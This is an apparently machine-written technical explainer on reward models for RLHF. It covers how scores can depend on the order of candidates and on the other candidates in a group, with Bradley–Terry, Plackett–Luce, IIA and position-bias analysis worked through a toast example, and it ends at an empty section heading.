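# Order and group-composition invariance in reward models trained on ranked candidates

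## How a reward model reads candidates, alone or in a group

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one or more candidate outputs (answers, summaries, images) and returns a judgement of their quality, usually as a number. Developers train it on comparisons of candidates made by people or other models. They then use it in place of those judges, either to pick the best of several outputs or to supply the reward when training another model, the policy, by reinforcement learning. When the comparisons come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

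Some reward models score each candidate separately, while others read several candidates together. Joint reading often takes less compute and allows direct comparison, but a candidate's score can then change with its position in the list or with the other candidates in the group, even if its text stays the same.

### From a ranking to a reward

Suppose a prompt asks for a short toast at a colleague's retirement, and a language model writes four candidates. Candidate A is built around a joke, B is warm and conventional, C makes the same points as B at twice the length, and D is two stiff sentences. Annotators rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst.

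The usual way to learn from such a ranking is to break it into pairs. A ranking of K candidates contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each candidate can be paired with K−1 others, and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. The toast ranking gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank players and teams from the results of their matches, links these pairs to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of candidate $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

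$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the annotated pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the model gives A and B the same score, the loss on that pair is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.13 when A leads by two points and rises to about 2.13 when B does. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the formula assumes that every answer has one fixed true utility, that each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution.

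*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied this loss to rankings of four to nine responses, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap, since each response in a ranking of K appears in K−1 of them. When the team mixed all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training item, which also meant the model had to process each response only once.

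The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to the scores of all four toasts doesn't change it. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and the InstructGPT team had to set the zero point manually before using the scores as rewards.

### Three input formats

Reward models differ in how many candidates they read in one call. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise model as a function that maps a prompt and one response to a number, and a pairwise model as one that maps a prompt and two responses to the better response. A groupwise model, which many papers call "listwise", reads the whole group.

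| Format | Reads in one call | Returns | Calls for G candidates | G = 4 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one candidate | a score | G | 4 | 10 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | two candidates | the better one, or a probability | G(G−1)/2 | 6 | 45 |
| Groupwise | all G candidates | a score for each, a ranking, or both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pairwise row counts each pair in one order only; showing both orders doubles the count. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods that need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament needs roughly G log G, and comparing every candidate with one sampled reference needs a number proportional to G. The paper adds that the loss in performance from using a single reference has not been quantified.

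There are two kinds of groupwise model. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative model that writes out its reasoning, then a score for each response and a ranking from best to worst. The model in *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores responses without generating text. It joins the prompt and all the responses into one sequence, with a separator between responses, and a small network converts the internal state at the end of each response into a score.

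The number of calls matters most when the scores feed reinforcement learning, and above all in one widely used method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G outputs from the policy for each prompt and obtains a reward $r_i$ for each of them. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline, in place of a second network that estimates expected reward, and in the version that *RankBuffer* (2026) gives, output $i$ receives the advantage

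$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, std its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Every training step thus calls for G fresh verdicts per prompt, and only the differences inside the group count.

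### What joint reading buys, and what it exposes the model to

Because GRPO uses the differences between rewards, a pointwise model has to score similar answers very precisely, each without seeing the others. *RankBuffer* describes the usual failure, in which independently assigned rewards bunch together or tie, leaving advantages that are zero or just noise. The paper illustrates this with the advantages from one training step, which is little evidence of how often it happens, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that reads all four toasts together can at least detect that B and C make the same points and that C is twice as long.

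Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose groupwise scoring for this reason in *Qwen-Image-PE*, where they trained a model to expand short image requests into detailed prompts. A multimodal judge scored all the resulting images in one grid, separately for lighting, composition, layout and detail. They argue that scoring images alone gives the judge no shared visual references for subtle differences, and that comparing pairs gives it no view of the whole group. Because their judge is sensitive to the order of the images, they average its scores over several shuffled grids. For G images, D criteria and K grids, the method needs DK calls, compared with DG for pointwise scoring and D·G(G−1)/2 for all pairs. With eight images, four criteria and two grids, that is 8 calls, compared with 32 and 112.

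A groupwise call is longer, though, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in calls. With four responses, Yang and colleagues found that joint scoring cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 3.9 on video questions, where the video makes up most of the input and the model needs to process it only once. The factor was about 2.0 on image questions, where the responses make up a larger share of the input.

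It is less clear whether joint reading also makes the verdicts better. On one base model, Yang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 64.8% for joint scoring and 54.0% for single scoring. On another, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and single scoring was slightly ahead on the benchmarks that contain only pairs. The two methods also used different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading responses together. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results. The shared context helped them score documents for question answering but not passages for relevance, and it helped them rank responses on only some collections.

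Reading candidates as a group lets a reward model compare them, but it can also make their scores depend on their order. In the model of Yang and colleagues, as in most language models, a word can draw only on the words before it. If the toasts stand in the order A, B, C, D, the model scores A without any knowledge of the others and scores D with all three in view. Reversing the list gives A the full context and D none, and the design doesn't guarantee that A's score will stay the same. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to discourage the model from favouring one position, but later responses are still scored with more context than earlier ones.

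### Two kinds of invariance

Fix the prompt, and write $s(a\mid C,\pi)$ for the score that candidate $a$ receives when the model reads the group $C$ in the order $\pi$. A model has order invariance if

$$s(a\mid C,\pi)=s(a\mid C,\pi')\quad\text{for every } a \text{ in } C \text{ and all orders } \pi,\pi'.$$

Frohmann and colleagues write a score as the sum of its average over all orders, here $\bar s(a\mid C)$, and an order residual, the part that changes when only the order changes. Order invariance means that the residual is always zero. For a pairwise model that returns only a winner, it means that the same candidate wins after a swap. Accuracy figures can hide violations of order invariance. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B had similar accuracy in both orders but gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the order was reversed.

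Composition invariance concerns a candidate's companions, the other members of its group. Two candidates $a$ and $b$ must keep their relative order in any groups $C$ and $C'$ that contain them both:

$$\bar s(a\mid C)>\bar s(b\mid C)\iff \bar s(a\mid C')>\bar s(b\mid C').$$

In the strong form, each candidate's score also stays the same, $\bar s(a\mid C)=\bar s(a\mid C')$. Using the averages $\bar s$ separates the effect of the other candidates from the effect of position. The definition is related to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition in choice theory that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added or removed.

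A reward model can be invariant to order but not to group composition, or the reverse. A scorer that rates each toast by its resemblance to the group's average toast is unaffected by order, but replacing C and D could change whether A or B scores higher. A scorer that rates each toast on its own merits and adds a fixed bonus to whichever comes first fails order invariance. Averaged over all orders, however, every toast gets the bonus equally often, so A and B keep their relative order whatever the other toasts are.

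A pointwise model has both properties at scoring time. It computes $s(a\mid C,\pi)=r(x,a)$, and neither $C$ nor $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side, so changing them does not change the score. Some pointwise models, such as the one Song and colleagues trained, write a critique before they give a score. Because such a model samples its text, it can give the same toast different scores on two runs. This variation is random and does not depend on the toast's position or on the other candidates in the group.

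After the candidates are scored, GRPO computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A toast with a fixed pointwise score therefore gets a lower advantage in a strong group than in a weak one of similar spread. The ranking within the group stays the same, because GRPO shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts. Pairwise verdicts have to be converted into scores before GRPO can use them. If the score is the share of comparisons won, then the score, and possibly the ranking, depends on which opponents were in the group.

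### Companions at scoring time and companions in the training data

So far, "depends on the group" has referred to the candidates that the model reads together when it assigns a score. It can also refer to the candidates that annotators compared with one another to produce the training data. A pointwise model's score for a candidate doesn't depend on the other candidates present at scoring time, but it can still depend on which candidates the annotators compared.

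The reason lies in what the Bradley–Terry loss does when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the result for an idealised case, in which comparisons are unlimited and every candidate is free to take any score. The learned scores then rank candidates exactly by their Borda score, a quantity from voting theory:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

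This is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to an opponent drawn from $D$, the distribution of candidates in the comparison data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result for annotators who differ in ways the data do not record. Because the probability depends on $D$, changing the opponents can change the ranking.

In the toast example, suppose the ranking comes from five annotators. Three ranked the toasts A, B, C, D. The other two disliked the joke and ranked them B, C, D, A. A majority prefers the alphabetically earlier toast in every pair, so A, B, C, D fairly represents the majority view. If a pointwise model is trained only on comparisons between A and B, A wins 60% of them and gets the higher score. If it is instead trained on comparisons among all four toasts, with each pair equally common, A still wins 60% against each opponent. B wins only 40%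 against A but 100% against C and D, which averages 80%, so B gets the higher score even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B.

Paraphrases of D in the training group would widen B's lead, because each one adds an opponent that B always beats and A beats only three times in five. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical concern, since a language model asked the same question many times tends to produce variants of a few answers, and the number of variants reflects the sampling process as much as human preference. If developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, as many projects do, the loss favours the candidate that wins the most pairs by majority, and A stays first whichever other candidates are in the group.

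Real preference data are much sparser than the idealised case. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling each response is typically compared with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, and the model has to infer everything else from similarities between texts. The theorem does not carry over exactly to that setting, but what the data record about each response still depends on which other response it was compared with.

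The two kinds of dependence need different tests. Reordering or replacing candidates at scoring time can reveal that a groupwise model's scores depend on the order of the candidates or on which others are in the input. The same test will always find no dependence in a pointwise model, even if the grouping of the training data caused the model to score B above A. Detecting that effect requires retraining the model on different groups.

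## What theory says about order and companions

A joint scorer can learn to favor a position only if it can tell positions apart and using position lowers its training loss. Nearly all current language models can tell positions apart. Using position lowers the loss whenever the better answers in the training data tend to appear in particular positions.

### How position reaches the score

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that uses an operation called attention to let each token (a word or part of a word) draw information from other tokens. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that only two of a transformer's operations depend on a candidate's position. Causal attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so moving a candidate changes what it can draw on. Position encodings change how strongly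 one token draws on another according to their places in the text.

These two operations tend to favour opposite ends of the input. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced how influence builds up under causal attention. The third token draws on the first directly and, from the second layer on, also indirectly through the second token, which by then carries information from the first. Each further layer adds more of these indirect routes. They proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% exponentially as the number of layers grows.

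Encodings that weaken attention with distance work against this. In one common type, the attention score falls by $m$ with each token of distance, and the most influential token after $t$ layers is about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m=0.1$, that is 114 tokens back after 12 layers and 228 after 24.

In practice, later tokens keep some influence even in very deep networks. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by accounting for residual connections, which carry each token's own state past the attention step unchanged. In their model, the first token gains all the influence only if the total weight on attention grows without bound as layers are added. At realistic depths, influence is usually U-shaped, higher at both ends of the input than in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance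 between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

The theory establishes that a joint scorer has access to candidates' positions and that different positions have unequal influence on the model's final state. It doesn't predict which position the model will favor, because greater influence could raise or lower a candidate's score, depending on what the model has learned to do with the information.

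### What position is worth in training

Suppose that the better answer stands first in 70% of training pairs. Take a model that ignores the text entirely and gives the first candidate a fixed lead of $b$ points. Its expected Bradley–Terry loss, and the slope of that loss, are

$$L(b)=-0.7\log\sigma(b)-0.3\log\sigma(-b),\qquad L'(b)=\sigma(b)-0.7.$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(b)=0.7$, which gives $b=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. At that value the loss is 0.611, down from 0.693 with no lead, even though the model has not used the content of either answer.

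A model that does read the answers gains from adding the same term. Suppose the text alone gives a probability $p$ that toast A is better than toast B, and that the 70% figure holds regardless of what the texts contain. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds for A are then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+0.85\ \text{ if A stands first},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}-0.85\ \text{ if A stands second}.$$

For any pair with $p$ between 30% and 70%, the order decides which candidate wins. With $p$ at 90%, A wins in both orders, but its probability is 95% in one and 79% in the other. These inferences are correct for the training data, but they become errors when the model scores candidates whose order carries no information, such as fresh samples from a policy.

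The incentive to rely on position can be far stronger in groups. If a developer feeds the model each annotated ranking in its stored order, from best to worst, position alone reveals the whole ranking, and the loss can fall almost to zero even if the model ignores the candidates' content.

Random swapping removes the incentive because the better answer comes first half the time. The slope becomes $\sigma(b)-0.5$, so the best value of $b$ is zero. If the developer swaps each pair once at random and keeps that order, some imbalance remains by chance. With 1,000 pairs, the share of better answers in first place has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.06 in log-odds. Showing every pair in both orders removes this imbalance.

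Wu and colleagues observed small networks learning such a shortcut. They trained attention-only networks to read eight labelled items followed by a query, and to return the label of the item from the query's class. In one training set, the matching item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while a network with causal attention and no encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The task is artificial and the networks had only two layers, but the experimenters controlled the answer's position, so the design isolates the cause.

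### The order average and the order residual

In symbols, the split that Frohmann and colleagues make between a score's order average $\bar s$ and its order residual $\delta$ is

$$s(a\mid C,\pi)=\bar s(a\mid C)+\delta(a\mid C,\pi),\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(a\mid C,\pi)]=0,$$

so a candidate's residuals average to zero over all orders. If toast A scores 1.2 when it stands before B and 0.4 when it stands after, its average is 0.8 and its residuals are +0.4 and −0.4.

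The decomposition covers only reorderings of a fixed group. Replacing B with another toast changes $C$, so the residual does not measure the effect of that replacement. Frohmann and colleagues define the width effect separately, as the difference between a candidate's order average in a group and its score when the model scores it alone. A scorer that rates each toast by its resemblance to the group's average has no residual but can have a large width effect.

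If the labels don't depend on order, removing the residual by averaging can never raise a convex loss. Write $m(\pi)$ for the lead of the candidate that the annotators preferred when the model reads the group in order $\pi$. The Bradley–Terry loss on that lead, $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[m(\pi)]\big)\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(m(\pi))\big].$$

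The left side is the loss after averaging the scores over orders. The right side is the expected loss from scoring the group once in a random order. Suppose A is the better toast and leads by 2 points when it comes first but trails by 1 when it comes second. The losses for the two orders are 0.13 and 1.31, so the right side is their mean, 0.72. The average lead is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47 on the left side. The inequality holds for every group, so it also holds for any dataset of groups.

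The condition on the labels matters. In the dataset where the better answer comes first 70% of the time, averaging the text-blind model over both orders cancels its preference for the first answer and raises the loss from 0.611 to 0.693. A developer who tests on unshuffled data from the same source could therefore conclude that averaging makes the model worse.

The result does not extend to accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex function of the lead. Suppose the better toast leads by 1 point in one order and trails by 3 in the other. A single random order ranks the pair correctly half the time. Averaging the two orders gives a lead of −1, so the averaged scorer always ranks the pair incorrectly, even though averaging lowers the expected loss from 1.68 to 1.31.

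### Why shuffling does not force invariance

On fully shuffled data, the best possible scorer is order-invariant. If the score differences between candidates change with their order, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging the scores over all orders would improve the scorer. But training searches only the functions that a particular network can compute, and it stops after a finite number of steps, so a trained reward model may still depend on order.

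Requiring order invariance severely restricts what the network can compute in the design of Yang and colleagues, which scores the first candidate without access to the others. To be order-invariant, the scorer would have to give each candidate the same score in every position as in the first, so every score would depend only on the prompt and that candidate. The scorer would then be a pointwise model that makes no comparisons between candidates. This limit does not apply to the scorer of Frohmann and colleagues, because it takes its scores from an answer section placed after all the candidates.

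Even where a network could be invariant, the pressure towards invariance is weak. For a small residual in the lead, the extra loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\bar m)\big(1-\sigma(\bar m)\big)\operatorname{Var}_\pi[m(\pi)],$$

where $\bar m$ is the average lead. If a candidate leads by 0.5 on average and the lead moves by 0.4 either way with order, the residual adds about 0.019 to a loss of 0.47. With an average lead of 3, the same residual adds only about 0.004. There are also many orders to cover. Four candidates have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million, while training typically shows each group in only a few.

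Wu and colleagues also tested this case by placing the matching item uniformly at random among the eight positions, so that its position carried no information about the answer. The trained networks still retrieved items near the beginning more accurately in most settings, and adding layers consistently pushed the bias towards earlier positions. To rule out differences in content, the researchers compared sequences with the same items in swapped positions. The remaining bias in these networks came from the architecture, so shuffling can remove a bias that the labels reward but may leave an architectural one.

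### Why removing a candidate can leave the rest unchanged

Shuffling keeps a group intact. Subgroup resampling removes some of its members and assumes that the annotators' order for the others still applies. The usual justification comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe it as a series of choices from the top down. Each candidate has a positive worth $w_i=e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score, and at every step the chance of picking a candidate is its share of the worth that remains. The probability of the ranking $1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K$ is

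$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{w_j}{w_j+w_{j+1}+\dots+w_K}.$$

If toasts A, B, C and D have worths 4, 2, 1 and 1, then A comes first with probability 4/8, B comes next with probability 2/4, and C then comes before D with probability 1/2. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability 1/8, the product of these three. With two candidates, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

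An equivalent description, used in a proof in *Mult-DPO* (2026), makes it easy to see the effect of removing a candidate. Each candidate has an independent clock that rings after a random time $T_i$, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate $w_i$. The ranking is the order in which the clocks ring.

1. The chance that clock $i$ rings first is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Plackett–Luce probability of first place.
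2. Exponential clocks have no memory. Given that a clock has not yet rung, its remaining waiting time has the same distribution as at the start.
3. After the first ring, the remaining clocks therefore begin a new race with the same rates. Repeating the argument gives the whole Plackett–Luce formula.

Removing D's clock does not change when the other clocks ring, because they are independent of it, so the probabilities of the different orders of A, B and C stay the same. The order of any subset therefore follows a Plackett–Luce model with the original worths, a property that *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) describes as convenient for calculation.

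The toasts are an example of this. Without D, the chance of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. Adding the probabilities of the complete rankings that keep A, B, C in that order, with D in each possible place, gives the same figure. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) presents the general form of this method.

| Complete ranking | Probability |
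|---|---|
| D, A, B, C | 1/8 × 4/7 × 2/3 = 4.8% |
| A, D, B, C | 4/8 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 8.3% |
| A, B, D, C | 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 12.5% |
| A, B, C, D | 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 12.5% |
| Total with A, B, C in that order | 38.1% |

Under this model, it makes no difference whether an annotator ranked only three toasts or ranked four and the developer later deleted one. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this context independence. A developer can train on any of the 11 subgroups of two or more toasts in an annotated group of four, keeping the annotated order in each. However, the subgroups overlap, so they all repeat information from a single ranking.

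The developer must also choose the subgroup without looking at the ranking. Suppose annotators rank A, B and C, and the developer keeps only the first and last candidates to get a clear contrast. When those two are A and B, the odds that A is first are 10 to 3, although the worths imply 2 to 1. A model trained on these pairs would exaggerate A's lead over B.

Resampling works without the full Plackett–Luce model as long as an annotator gives each toast a value that does not depend on the other toasts and then sorts by value, since deleting a toast leaves the other values unchanged. Fang and colleagues note that the Plackett–Luce model results when each value is the candidate's score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve.

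The assumption fails if companions change the values themselves. For example, an annotator who has just read the long-winded toast C may find B pleasantly short. Deleting C from the ranking does not undo that effect, so the remaining order of A and B may differ from the order the annotator would have given if shown only those two.

### Near-copies and the odds between two candidates

Plackett–Luce also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), since the odds that an annotator picks A rather than B as the best are $w_A/w_B$ whatever other candidates are in the group. If A has a worth of 4 and B has a worth of 2, the odds are 2 to 1.

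Real choices can break this rule when some candidates are near-copies. Suppose A and B are the only toasts, with worths of 4 and 2, so B's chance of first place is 2/6, or 1/3. If we add A′, a copy of A with one adjective changed and the same worth, B's chance falls to 2/10, or 1/5.

People who are indifferent between A and A′ would not choose as the model predicts. If one person in three prefers B to A, that person should still prefer B when A′ is added, so B keeps its share of 1/3 and A and A′ split the other 2/3 equally. The odds of A against B then move from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates IIA. The model also gives a probability of 27% to rankings that place B between A and A′, which an indifferent person would never produce. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which adding a bus of another colour should not change a traveller's choice between car and bus.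 Fang and colleagues report that critics often call IIA too restrictive, but that researchers keep using it because it makes the mathematics tractable.

The example counts against IIA as a description of choices, but it does not show that a reward model should rank A and B differently when A′ is present. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B; the share of first choices has changed only because two almost identical toasts now divide the same supporters. Deleting A′ also leaves the order of A and B unchanged in each person's ranking, so such near-copies do not make subgroup resampling invalid, but they do cause problems when a developer fits a single set of worths to the results.

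### The argument of *RLHF and IIA*

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argued that this mismatch can reverse what a reward model learns. Their example has three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, a model that satisfies IIA predicts that each message will be chosen a third of the time, although adding a synonym for "cat" should not reduce the share for "dog". They reason that preferences over text generally violate IIA, since almost any message has others that mean nearly the same thing.

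To show the effect on training, they assume two kinds of people and two kinds of message. Sixty per cent of people want the first kind, 40% want the second, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. Annotators see three messages, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, and name only their favourite. The majority's choices split evenly between its two messages, so each gets 30% of the total, while the minority message gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares scores the minority message $\log(0.4/0.3)\approx 0.29$ higher than each of the others, and a policy trained on that reward learns to write the kind of message most people do not want. If annotators instead see one message of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the reward model correctly scores the majority message higher.

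Xu and colleagues then prove a general result for this two-type setting. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the majority's kind among the responses that the policy samples, and let $k\ge3$ be the group size. With enough data, training ends with a policy that produces only the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^k}{1-\zeta^k-(1-\zeta)^k}.$$

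$F$ is the average share of majority-type messages in groups that contain both types. The condition therefore compares a type's share of the places in these groups with its share of the choices. If its share of the places is larger, each of its messages looks worse than average. With $\zeta=0.8$ and groups of four, $F$ is 0.66, so a majority of 60% loses. For pairs, $F$ is always 1/2, because a pair with both types contains one of each, so the majority wins. In larger groups, a policy that already favours popular answers fills the groups with them, which makes the majority more likely to lose.

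The same result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even on pairs because they use the policy's own probability for each message as its score. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the majority's kind of message has 60% support, and there are ten possible messages of that kind and $N$ of the other, inclusive learning gives the majority's kind a total probability of $15/(15+N)$. That is 60% when $N$ is 10 and 13% when $N$ is 100. In this case, alternative wordings distort the outcome even if no annotator sees them.

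They also tested the argument on a reward model built from a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. To answer whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, they sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated an annotator who looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The annotator chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of group size.

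One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 groups of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs agreed with the annotator about 70% of the time. The one trained on groups of four agreed less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The theory predicts this reversal because 30% of the choices in the groups of four went to the single concise answer from GPT-3.5, while the three informative answers from GPT-4 split the other 70% and got about 23% each.

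The experiment supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. The reported results come from one question, simulated annotators and a deliberately uneven mix of answers, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. The reward model took one answer at a time as input, so the effect came entirely from the composition of the training groups.

### Complete rankings and pairs

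In the setting of Xu and colleagues, annotators choose only their favourite message. Complete rankings carry more information, and they change the result. The table assumes the same 60/40 population, but each person now ranks all the messages, placing the kind they like first and ordering equivalent messages at random. It shows the worth that a minority message would have under each training loss with unlimited data, when a majority message has a worth of 1. A value above 1 means the reward model wrongly ranks the minority message above the majority one.

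| Training loss | Two majority messages, one minority | One majority message, four minority |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Complete ranking, Plackett–Luce | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Every pair in the complete ranking, Bradley–Terry | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Using the complete ranking corrects the reversal in the first group but causes one in the second, where the minority's message has four versions. Only splitting the ranking into pairs recovers the true 40-to-60 odds in both groups.

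Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger group into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In their example, the conversion works only if the annotators have also ranked the messages they rejected. If they named only a favourite, pairing it with each rejected message still gives the minority message 40 wins for every 30 losses, because people who chose one majority message leave no record of how they compare the other one with the minority message.

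Pairs from complete rankings do so well here because the population has only two kinds of people, and a single set of worths can match every pairwise share. With more kinds of people, a single set generally can't match them all, and the mix of candidates matters again, as it did when B overtook A after C and D joined the toast group.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend the concern to ordinary pairwise training in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They describe the results of Xu and colleagues as mainly about two-type populations and three-way comparisons. They call a method robust if adding a copy of an existing answer changes every learned score by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the copy is close enough. The standard method, Bradley–Terry training with a penalty on large scores, fails this test even when the data reproduce the population's pairwise preferences exactly.

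The remedy proposed by Procaccia and colleagues gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then splits the existing weight with its original and adds little to the total. They prove that the weighted method is robust if similar answers have similar value to every annotator.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate both methods with descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions centred on romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those centred on art did after near-copies were added. Under weighted training, the averages hardly changed. They chose the case to show the problem clearly and draw no conclusion about how common it is.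 The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, far more than real preference data usually contain.

A single language model used as the sole annotator may also lack one consistent set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. The models' choices contained more contradictions than random noise around one ordering could produce, even when the prompt and presentation order were fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted new choices better than a single one, though one ordering was effectively enough for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks. Where a mixture is necessary, one model's rankings resemble those from a divided population, and the scores fitted to them can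 depend on which candidates were in the group.

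## Audits that change only the order

To test whether a model depends on order, an auditor runs it on the same candidates in two or more orders and counts how often the verdict changes. The instructions also stay fixed, so a change can come only from the order or from randomness in the model's output. The auditor doesn't need human labels to count these changes.

Published audits cover both trained reward models and prompted judges. Prompted judges are general language models that are instructed to compare answers but not specially trained to do so. Results for one type of model are weak evidence about the other, and most audits of either type use only pairs of answers.

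### Flip rates, accuracy and rank correlation

When a model compares a pair in both orders, it can be right twice, wrong twice, or right only once. The flip rate is the share of pairs it gets right only once. The table shows three imaginary models that each compare the six pairs of toasts in both orders.

| Model | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Flipped | Flip rate | Mean accuracy | Accuracy if both orders must be right |
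|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% | 67% | 33% |

X has the lowest flip rate and Y the highest mean accuracy, but they tie on both-orders accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. X and Z have the same mean accuracy, although Z's preference flips on four of the six pairs. Mean accuracy always equals both-orders accuracy plus half the flip rate, so any two of these figures give the third.

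The flip rate also doesn't show which position a model favours. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds a score called preference fairness, which runs from −1 for a model that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the second. A score of zero can mean that nothing flips, or that flips towards the two positions cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test with 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 questions, which is close to even, but position had a statistically significant effect on 24.

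For larger groups, auditors can compare the rankings a model gives under different presentation orders, using a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Suppose a groupwise model ranks the toasts A, B, C, D in one presentation and A, D, C, B in another. The winner is the same, but only three of the six pairs agree, so τ is 0. If the second ranking is instead B, A, C, D, τ is 0.67, but the winner has changed. The second case should worry a developer who only wants the best toast more than the first, while the reverse is true for one who uses the whole ranking as a training signal.

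Scores can also change without changing any rank. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) therefore measures the average absolute and squared differences between a judge's outputs in the two orders. Asking judges to answer without written reasoning always lowered the squared difference on pairs, even where it raised the absolute difference, because squaring gives most weight to a few extreme changes.

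A model that samples its output may change its verdict even when the order stays the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) corrects for this by sending each original prompt twice. It defines the excess as the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change on repetition. If 12% change after a swap and 9% on repetition, the excess is 3 percentage points.

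### Trained reward models

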